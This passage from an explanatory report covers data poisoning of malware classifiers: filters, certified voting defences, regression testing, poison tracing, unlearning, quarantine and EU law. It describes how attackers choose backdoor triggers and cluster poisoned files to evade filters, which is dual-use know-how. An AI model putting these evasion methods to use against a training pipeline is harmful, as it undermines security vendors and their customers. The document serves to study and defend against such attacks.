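| Density clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 74% | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84% |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 71% | 328 | 45,000 | 79% |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99% | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |

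When Isolation Forest used only the 32 most important features, it removed all of the conspicuous poison and lost under 4% of the clean harmless files. On the full feature list it found about 1% of the poison, presumably because thousands of irrelevant features hid the difference between poisoned and clean files.

Spectral signatures did little better than chance. The filter removed 962 of the 6,000 poisoned files, while deleting 15% of the harmless files at random would remove about 900. The method normally works on a neural network's activations, but a tree model has none, so the researchers applied it to the features instead. Against the blended trigger, Isolation Forest was about as good as random deletion, and the other two filters were worse.

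### Filters designed for security data

The defence in the 2024 paper by Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues is based on the fact that an attacker who can't control labels has to put a clean-label backdoor into files labelled harmless. The defence needs no trusted dataset and works with any type of model.

1. Reduce the data to its most important features, 16 for Windows programs.
2. Group the files labelled harmless into dense clusters.
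3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malware.
4. Measure how badly the model fits each remaining cluster, and add the 5% of clusters that it fits best.
5. Retrain and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in the training set.
6. Discard the remaining clusters, or replace their important features with values from files already accepted.

Poisoned clusters should be among the last to enter, because a model trained without the trigger fits them badly. On 60,000 files from EMBER, discarding the last clusters cut the success rate of the conspicuous attacks from 34% to 7% at a poison fraction of 1%, and from 99% to 6% at 4%. At 2%, however, the success rate after filtering was still 21%. Each figure averages only two runs per attack strategy, so this exception may be due to chance.

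Replacing the features kept more data but gave poor protection. At a poison fraction of 2%, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 59% without any defence. A third version discarded only clusters that changed the model's fit unusually when they were added to training. It held the success rate of conspicuous attacks to between 5.6% and 7% at every size tested and cut that of the blended attack from as much as 49% to under 2%.

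These are good results, but models trained after the defence discarded clusters wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless files, compared with about 1.65% when it replaced features instead. Many vendors could not accept either rate. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defence could make poisoned files less likely to cluster, though this would probably make the attack less successful.

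The blended trigger had seemed less worrying because attacks using it succeeded less often. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues found in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026) that this weakness can largely disappear. They trained LightGBM on 120,000 files from the 2018 version of EMBER and varied the trigger's values while keeping its features and the 1% poison fraction fixed. The table shows attack success without a filter, followed by the share of poison that Isolation Forest would have caught.

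| Trigger | Random harmless files: success, caught | Files picked to strengthen the attack: success, caught |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 78%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| Moderately unusual | 46%, 26% | 94%, 6% |
| Blended | 47%, 0.1% | 87%, 0% |
| Closest to typical harmless files | 6%, 0% | 43%, 0% |

Unlike the Toronto study's figures, these success rates exclude malware that a clean model would have missed anyway, so they measure what poisoning adds. On newer files from EMBER2024, the conspicuous trigger succeeded 16% of the time when the attacker picked files at random and 99% when the attacker picked them carefully. The same filter can therefore catch all of the poison or none of it, so vendors should distrust any catch rate measured on a single attack.

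Utomo and colleagues changed only the feature lists and didn't build working programs, so real attacks may be less effective. They also didn't test the cluster-based defence from 2024, which had worked against an earlier blended trigger. A drift score such as CADE's is not a safe substitute, because attackers can poison its training data too.

### Formal guarantees and stronger attacks

A test against known attacks can't show how a filter will perform against new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to limit the damage from every attack that a given filter lets through. Let F be the set of samples that the filter accepts, n the number of clean samples and εn the number of poisoned ones. Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ fits a sample. For any θ, the worst average loss on new data is approximately at most

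(1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean data + ε × max ℓ(θ; x, y) over F

Each poisoned sample must lie in F, so it can contribute no more than the largest loss possible there. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, the poison equals 3% of the clean data, and no accepted sample can have a loss above 2. The worst-case loss is then 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. With the loss function in the paper, at most 11% of verdicts will therefore be wrong. If the filter accepts samples with losses up to 20, the limit rises to 0.65, which offers almost no protection.

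The guarantee assumes that there is enough data for performance in training to resemble performance on new data, and that removing legitimate outliers hardly changes the model. The calculation requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters during design, not for certifying a model in use. The guarantee doesn't cover tree models such as LightGBM, and it limits only the average loss, so an attacker could still plant a backdoor or cause a wrong verdict on a popular app.

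Filters that knew the true class centres worked much better on some data than on others. On two sets of images, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the error rate was guaranteed not to exceed 7% and 10% respectively, and no attack tested raised it above 4%. But on film reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion of the film, which gave the attacker many ways to stay within the filter's limits.

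A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. With poison at 30%, an attacker could shift the centres and raise the error rate on one image set to 40%. At 5% or less, both image sets remained safe. A vendor would avoid this problem by calculating the centres from a trusted set, provided the set still resembles current files.

Koh and colleagues later designed attacks to evade all five of their filters. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker added poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary mail, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The attacker had the large advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The attack had little effect on one of the image sets, as expected from the guarantee. Older attacks that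 ignored filters failed against these five, so simple filters are still useful against an unprepared attacker.

These attacks don't contradict the guarantee, which offered little protection for text to begin with. They break the assumption that harmful poison must lie far from clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also identifies this assumption as the weakness of common filters. Poisoned samples that sit close together each look normal to a filter based on neighbours, and in data with thousands of features, each sample can stay near its class centre and still do harm. Counting near-duplicates might reveal such groups, but none of the five filters does this.

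Voting among models gives a different guarantee, which holds even when poisoned files look normal. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues summarise, the defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. An added file enters only one part, so it can change only one vote and narrow the winning side's lead by at most two. Adding m files cannot change a verdict with a lead of more than 2m votes. With 250 parts, the method could protect half of the verdicts on a standard set of small images against nine added or deleted samples.

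The invented vendor could divide its 2.25 million monthly files into 250 parts of 9,000, train a model on each part, and have the models vote on each app. Five false copies of an app could then change at most five votes, so the app would be safe if its correct verdict led by more than ten votes. But a month of poisoning at 0.015% adds about 340 files, enough to reach every part. Models trained on only 9,000 files would also make more mistakes, and Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues rule out certified defences for security products because such defences reduce performance too much. A vendor could still keep its main model unchanged and use the vote as a second check on a short list of important apps, although nobody seems to have tested this on security data.

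## Testing the retrained model and recovering from poisoning

Some poisoned data will get past any filter, so the vendor has to test the retrained model before releasing it. The obvious test is to run the new version and the one already in service on the same files, each with the thresholds it would use on customers' machines. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because a new version can improve on average and still miss malware that the old one caught.

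### Files that the old version got right

Prediction churn is the share of decisions that change from one version of a model to the next. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, written for the security company FireEye, singles out "bad churn", the share of test files that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this the negative flip rate. For N test files,

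NFR = (number of files that f_old gets right and f_new gets wrong) / N

The positive flip rate (PFR) measures changes in the other direction. Accuracy falls by NFR − PFR, so it stays the same when the two rates are equal, however many verdicts change.

Krisiloff trained a LightGBM classifier on EMBER files from January to August 2017, then retrained it with the files it had misclassified from September and October. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version misclassified 246 files that the old one had classified correctly, a bad churn of 0.12%. Ghiani and colleagues found far more of these new errors in Android detectors that learned from new data with little or no access to the old data. After some updates, a detector missed 3% to 6% of the malware it had previously caught.

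Nobody had poisoned either dataset, so churn by itself is poor evidence of an attack. Where the changes fall matters more. The next table shows an invented test on 10,000 trusted files.

| Slice | Files | Old version right | New version right | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware family A | 100 | 98 | 8 | 90 | 0 |
| Other malware | 4,900 | 4,655 | 4,700 | 30 | 75 |
| Harmless software | 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,995 | 5 | 50 |
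| Total | 10,000 | 9,703 | 9,703 | 125 | 125 |

The new version has almost stopped detecting family A, even though both versions are 97.03% accurate and the churn is only 2.5%. The vendor therefore needs separate results for each important malware family, software maker and file type. Results for small slices are noisy, though. If verdicts are equally likely to change for better or worse, the probability that ten changes in one slice are all for the worse is 1/1,024. A vendor that checks 1,000 such slices should expect to see this about once.

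Some churn comes from the randomness of training. The vendor can measure it by training several versions on the same data and noting which files they disagree about. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) reports that such disagreement helps anticipate which predictions an update will change.

Tests should compare the old and retrained models' scores as well as their verdicts, because other rules may depend on the scores. Krisiloff imagines a system that generates an alert about a web address if the model's score is above 0.9, or above 0.5 when the address is also on a blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the blocklist rule can generate more alerts even if no score reaches 0.9.

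The vendor should repeat the comparison on recent files, where the new version should do better. But recent test labels come from the same outside products as the training labels, so a model that has learned spoofed labels can look more accurate because it reproduces them. If a new version does better on recent files but worse on the trusted set, it may have learned false labels, or it may have forgotten older malware.

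Several training methods reduce churn. When Krisiloff kept the old model and added 100 trees to it, newly wrong files fell from 246 to 113, with an accuracy of 99.34%. Ghiani and colleagues penalise a new model when its output differs from the old one's, especially on files the old one got right, which cut negative flips by up to half. These methods depend on the old model being sound. After a poisoning attack they could carry a backdoor into the replacement, so the vendor shouldn't base retraining on a suspect version.

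### Why a backdoor passes

A backdoor changes the verdict only on files that contain its trigger, and the vendor's test files don't contain the trigger. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out that an attacker who trains a model for someone else must keep it accurate on clean data to pass the buyer's validation.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, planted a backdoor in an Android malware detector using an attack called Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects a single malware family. At a poison fraction of 1%, the model classified 98.6% of ordinary test apps correctly but missed 99.9% of that family's malware when it carried the trigger. A clean model missed none of it. Reporting test results separately for that family would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because its test files had no trigger.

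If the vendor suspects a batch, it can copy the batch's unusual features into malware from the trusted set and compare the model's scores for the original and altered versions. This can expose a trigger if the vendor thinks to try it, but there are far too many possible patterns to test them all.

### Keeping the trusted set trustworthy

The trusted set should come from sources that an attacker would find hard to influence. For harmless files, the vendor can get installers directly from software makers. For malware, it can use files that its own analysts have taken apart, or that investigators recovered from real break-ins. Each slice needs enough files to show a failure. If an attack makes the model miss half of a family, a slice of ten files from that family will contain at least one miss with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, but a slice of two will contain no misses a quarter of the time.

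Many of these files also exist elsewhere, so the vendor has to keep secret which ones are in the set. An attacker who knew the list could test his poison to make sure it didn't change the model's verdicts on those files. Cinà and colleagues recommend that only authorised, trusted people be able to modify and validate training data, and that the system keep an audit trail of what they do. The same rules suit the trusted set, ideally with different staff from those who run the training pipeline. The vendor also has to keep the files and their near-duplicates out of the training data, or the model may pass because it has memorised them. Even without a leak, a team that uses the same set every month to pick the best of 50 candidate models will gradually fit its choices to that set.

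A test set needs updating, because a model can do well on last year's malware while missing this year's. But updates also give an attacker a chance to corrupt the set. If the antivirus products that label the training data also label the new test files, a spoofed app can enter both sets with the same false label. The test will then count a poisoned model's false verdict as correct and a sound model's verdict as wrong. Adding only files on which the labels and the current model agree is no safer, since a poisoned model may share the error.

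If the invented vendor replaces 5% of a 10,000-file trusted set each month and two analysts check each new file independently, they must do 1,000 reviews a month. At the vendor's full capacity of 80 reviews a day, that takes more than 12 days. If the vendor picks replacements at random, about 54% of the original files remain after a year. The vendor would need fewer reviews if it kept one part of the set fixed, to compare model versions over the years, and refreshed a smaller part to cover current threats. It should store each edition of the set so that it can retest old models if it later finds a false label.

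### Voting among models trained on separate data

A test on known files says little about the next attack, whereas deep partition aggregation, the voting method described earlier, gives a guarantee for each verdict. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assign every training sample to one of k parts, each with its own model, by a hash of the sample itself, so that adding other samples can't move it. If the winning class has n_1 votes and the other has n_2, the verdict can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

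⌊(n_1 − n_2 − t) / 2⌋

samples, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing class and 0 if not.

If 70 of 100 models call a file malicious, 30 call it harmless, and ties count as harmless, the formula gives (70 − 30 − 1) / 2 = 19.5, so the verdict withstands 19 poisoned samples. If each of those samples flipped a different model's vote, the result would be 51 to 49. A twentieth sample would make it 50 to 50, and the malware would pass. Relabelling an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data.

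No lead can exceed 100 votes, so the guarantee never covers more than 50 samples, however large the training set is. A month of poisoning at 0.015%, or about 340 files, would exceed that limit. The outcome of the vote might still not change, since the guarantee rests on the pessimistic assumption that a single sample can change a model's vote.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on images. The third column of the next table gives the number of training samples that can be added or removed with the verdicts on half of the test images provably unchanged.

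| Images | Models | Samples withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

On the photographs, the 50-model version gave the protection against nine samples, and both protection and accuracy were lower with 250 models. Splitting the data among more models adds votes, but the models become less accurate and their votes more divided. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, assigned in a planned pattern.

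In another version, every model learned from all the photographs without labels, and only the labels were divided among the models. Accuracy with 250 models was 90.3%, and half of the verdicts withstood 124 changed labels. But this version depends on the files themselves being trustworthy, and a vendor that accepts files from attackers can't assume that they are.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the voting guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. That condition can fail for malware. Nguyen and colleagues found that a clean model already missed almost 90% of the malware carrying one explanation-guided trigger, and 100 clean models might make the same mistake.

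Tests on security data are rarer than tests on images. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) includes malware detection in its evaluation of a related certified defence that also covers backdoors.

### Stopping the release and going back

Suppose the hypothetical vendor releases a model on the first of each month and discovers in June that one account has been sending poisoned files since 10 March. The April, May and June versions were all trained on those files, so the March version is the last sound one, even if the April version passed every test. The vendor can recover in five steps.

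1. Stop any pending release, and stop training on data from the suspect account.
2. Return customers to the March version, together with the thresholds and feature-extraction code that belong to it.
3. Use the lineage records to find every data set, model, drift detector, filter and baseline that used the suspect files, and every label that an affected model assigned.
4. Remove the suspect files, relabel what the affected models labelled, and retrain.
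5. Repeat the release tests, with the files that exposed the attack added permanently.

Step 3 is easy to leave incomplete. If the May model labelled some of June's files with its own predictions, deleting the account's files leaves those labels in place.

Rolling back to the March version also loses some detection, because that version was not trained on malware from the last three months. Signatures can catch exact copies of that malware in the meantime, but Ghiani and colleagues note that slight changes to a file can defeat them. If the attack only caused the model to block one harmless app, making an exception for that app while the vendor retrains may do less harm than a rollback.

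### Tracing an error to the files that caused it

Sometimes the vendor knows only that the model misclassified a particular file. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace such an error back to the training data. The system groups training samples by how they affect the model's parameters. It then approximately removes one group's influence from the model and checks whether the misclassification becomes less certain. If it doesn't, the system rules that group out. It regroups the remaining samples and repeats the process until only those suspected of being poisoned are left.

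In one image experiment, the loss for the wrong verdict was 0.09 at the start. It fell to 0.02 when the system removed a clean group and rose to 6.91 when it removed a poisoned one. Testing whole groups matters because a single poisoned sample often has too little effect to measure.

Shan and colleagues' system identified the poisoned samples behind a clean-label backdoor in an EMBER classifier with 99.2% precision and 98.2% recall, taking 58 minutes on average. Spectral signatures, adapted for the same task, had only 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall. With 6,000 poisoned files, the system would miss about 108 and wrongly flag about 48 clean files at these rates. The vendor can look up which accounts sent the flagged files and re-examine everything else from them, which may find many of the 108 missed files.

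Shan and colleagues tested their system against attackers who try to hide from it, but they left the malware backdoor out of those tests. The system also needs to start from a known error that poisoning caused, and ordinary evasion can produce the same error without any poisoned files in the training data.

Other tools, such as *UTrace*, trace an error to a contributor instead of a file. *UTrace* was tested on datasets including EMBER. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the malicious participants.

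### Removing poison without full retraining

Retraining on clean data is the most dependable repair, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) stress in *Potion* that retraining fails when unidentified poison stays in the training set, because the new model learns the trigger again. The effect of the remaining poison depends on which files were missed. In an image experiment by Shan and colleagues, the poisoned samples that their tracing missed had contributed little to the backdoor. Removing them lowered the attack's success by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for removing the same number of poisoned samples picked at random.

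Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen samples from a finished model. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned samples, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) combines unlearning with a search for the responsible samples. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on images and concludes that their success against poison varies significantly with the type of attack and its settings, even when the defender knows which samples are poisoned. One method preserved the model's accuracy when forgetting 2,500 samples but not when forgetting 5,000.

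For malware classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues. Their method, PBP, uses a small set of clean files to identify the neurons that probably carry the backdoor. It then trains the model further on clean files, periodically reversing the updates to those neurons to undo what they had learned. The table shows results with a clean set 10% the size of the training data.

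| Data | Poison fraction | Accuracy before and after | Triggered malware missed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, Windows | 0.5% | 99.0%, 96.6% | 99.2%, 17.8% |
| EMBER, Windows | 5% | 99.0%, 96.4% | 99.4%, 17.6% |
| AndroZoo, Android | 0.5% | 98.5%, 96.8% | 82.9%, 3.8% |
| AndroZoo, Android | 1% | 98.6%, 96.9% | 99.9%, 13.3% |
| AndroZoo, Android | 5% | 98.6%, 96.9% | 99.7%, 0.9% |

After ordinary further training on clean files, the backdoored EMBER model still missed over 99% of the triggered malware, so PBP is a real advance. But the abstract's claim that attack success falls to almost 0% doesn't hold for EMBER. The repair also lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 96.5%, which would mean 2,500 more wrong verdicts a day on the invented vendor's 100,000 files. Nguyen and colleagues don't separate false alarms from missed malware, and a vendor would need to know which increased.

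On the Android data, PBP also worked with 983 clean apps, equal to 1% of the training data. A vendor could take that many from its trusted set, but it would then need other files to test the repaired model. The method works on neural networks and can't repair a tree model such as LightGBM. A vendor that retrains every month might use such a repair until the next retraining, and otherwise go back to the last sound version.

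### Holding new data back

Quarantining new files before training on them makes some of these recoveries unnecessary. During the quarantine, antivirus products revise their verdicts, customers complain about false alarms, and investigators may expose an attacker's account. However, the model is then trained on older data. If the hypothetical vendor releases monthly and trains on everything up to the release date, its newest training file is 15 days old on average while the model is in service. A 30-day quarantine raises that average to 45 days, and a 90-day quarantine raises it to 105.

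The benefit of waiting shrinks with time. Suppose 2% of the vendor's 75,000 daily labels are wrong on arrival, 0.8% are still wrong after 30 days, and 0.5% after 90. Waiting 30 days corrects 900 labels from each day's intake, and waiting another 60 corrects only 225 more. In this example, a month is probably long enough for most files. Joyce and colleagues' results suggest that a month's delay does little harm for known malware families, but new families are the ones the vendor most needs to learn about quickly.

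The vendor can hold some files longer than others. It could admit files from long-standing partners after a week and files from new accounts after 90 days. It could also release malicious labels sooner than harmless ones, since products often miss new malware at first. The model would then learn about new threats sooner, but AndroVenom's spoofed apps would also get in sooner. The length of the quarantine makes no difference to clean-label poison, because its labels are already correct.

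### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to manage training, validation and test data properly, including its origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data.

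Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

Most malware classifiers and spam filters will probably fall outside both groups. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding rules. The exclusion also depends on the product's purpose, so a tool that an employer uses both to detect intruders and to evaluate workers' behaviour could still be high-risk.
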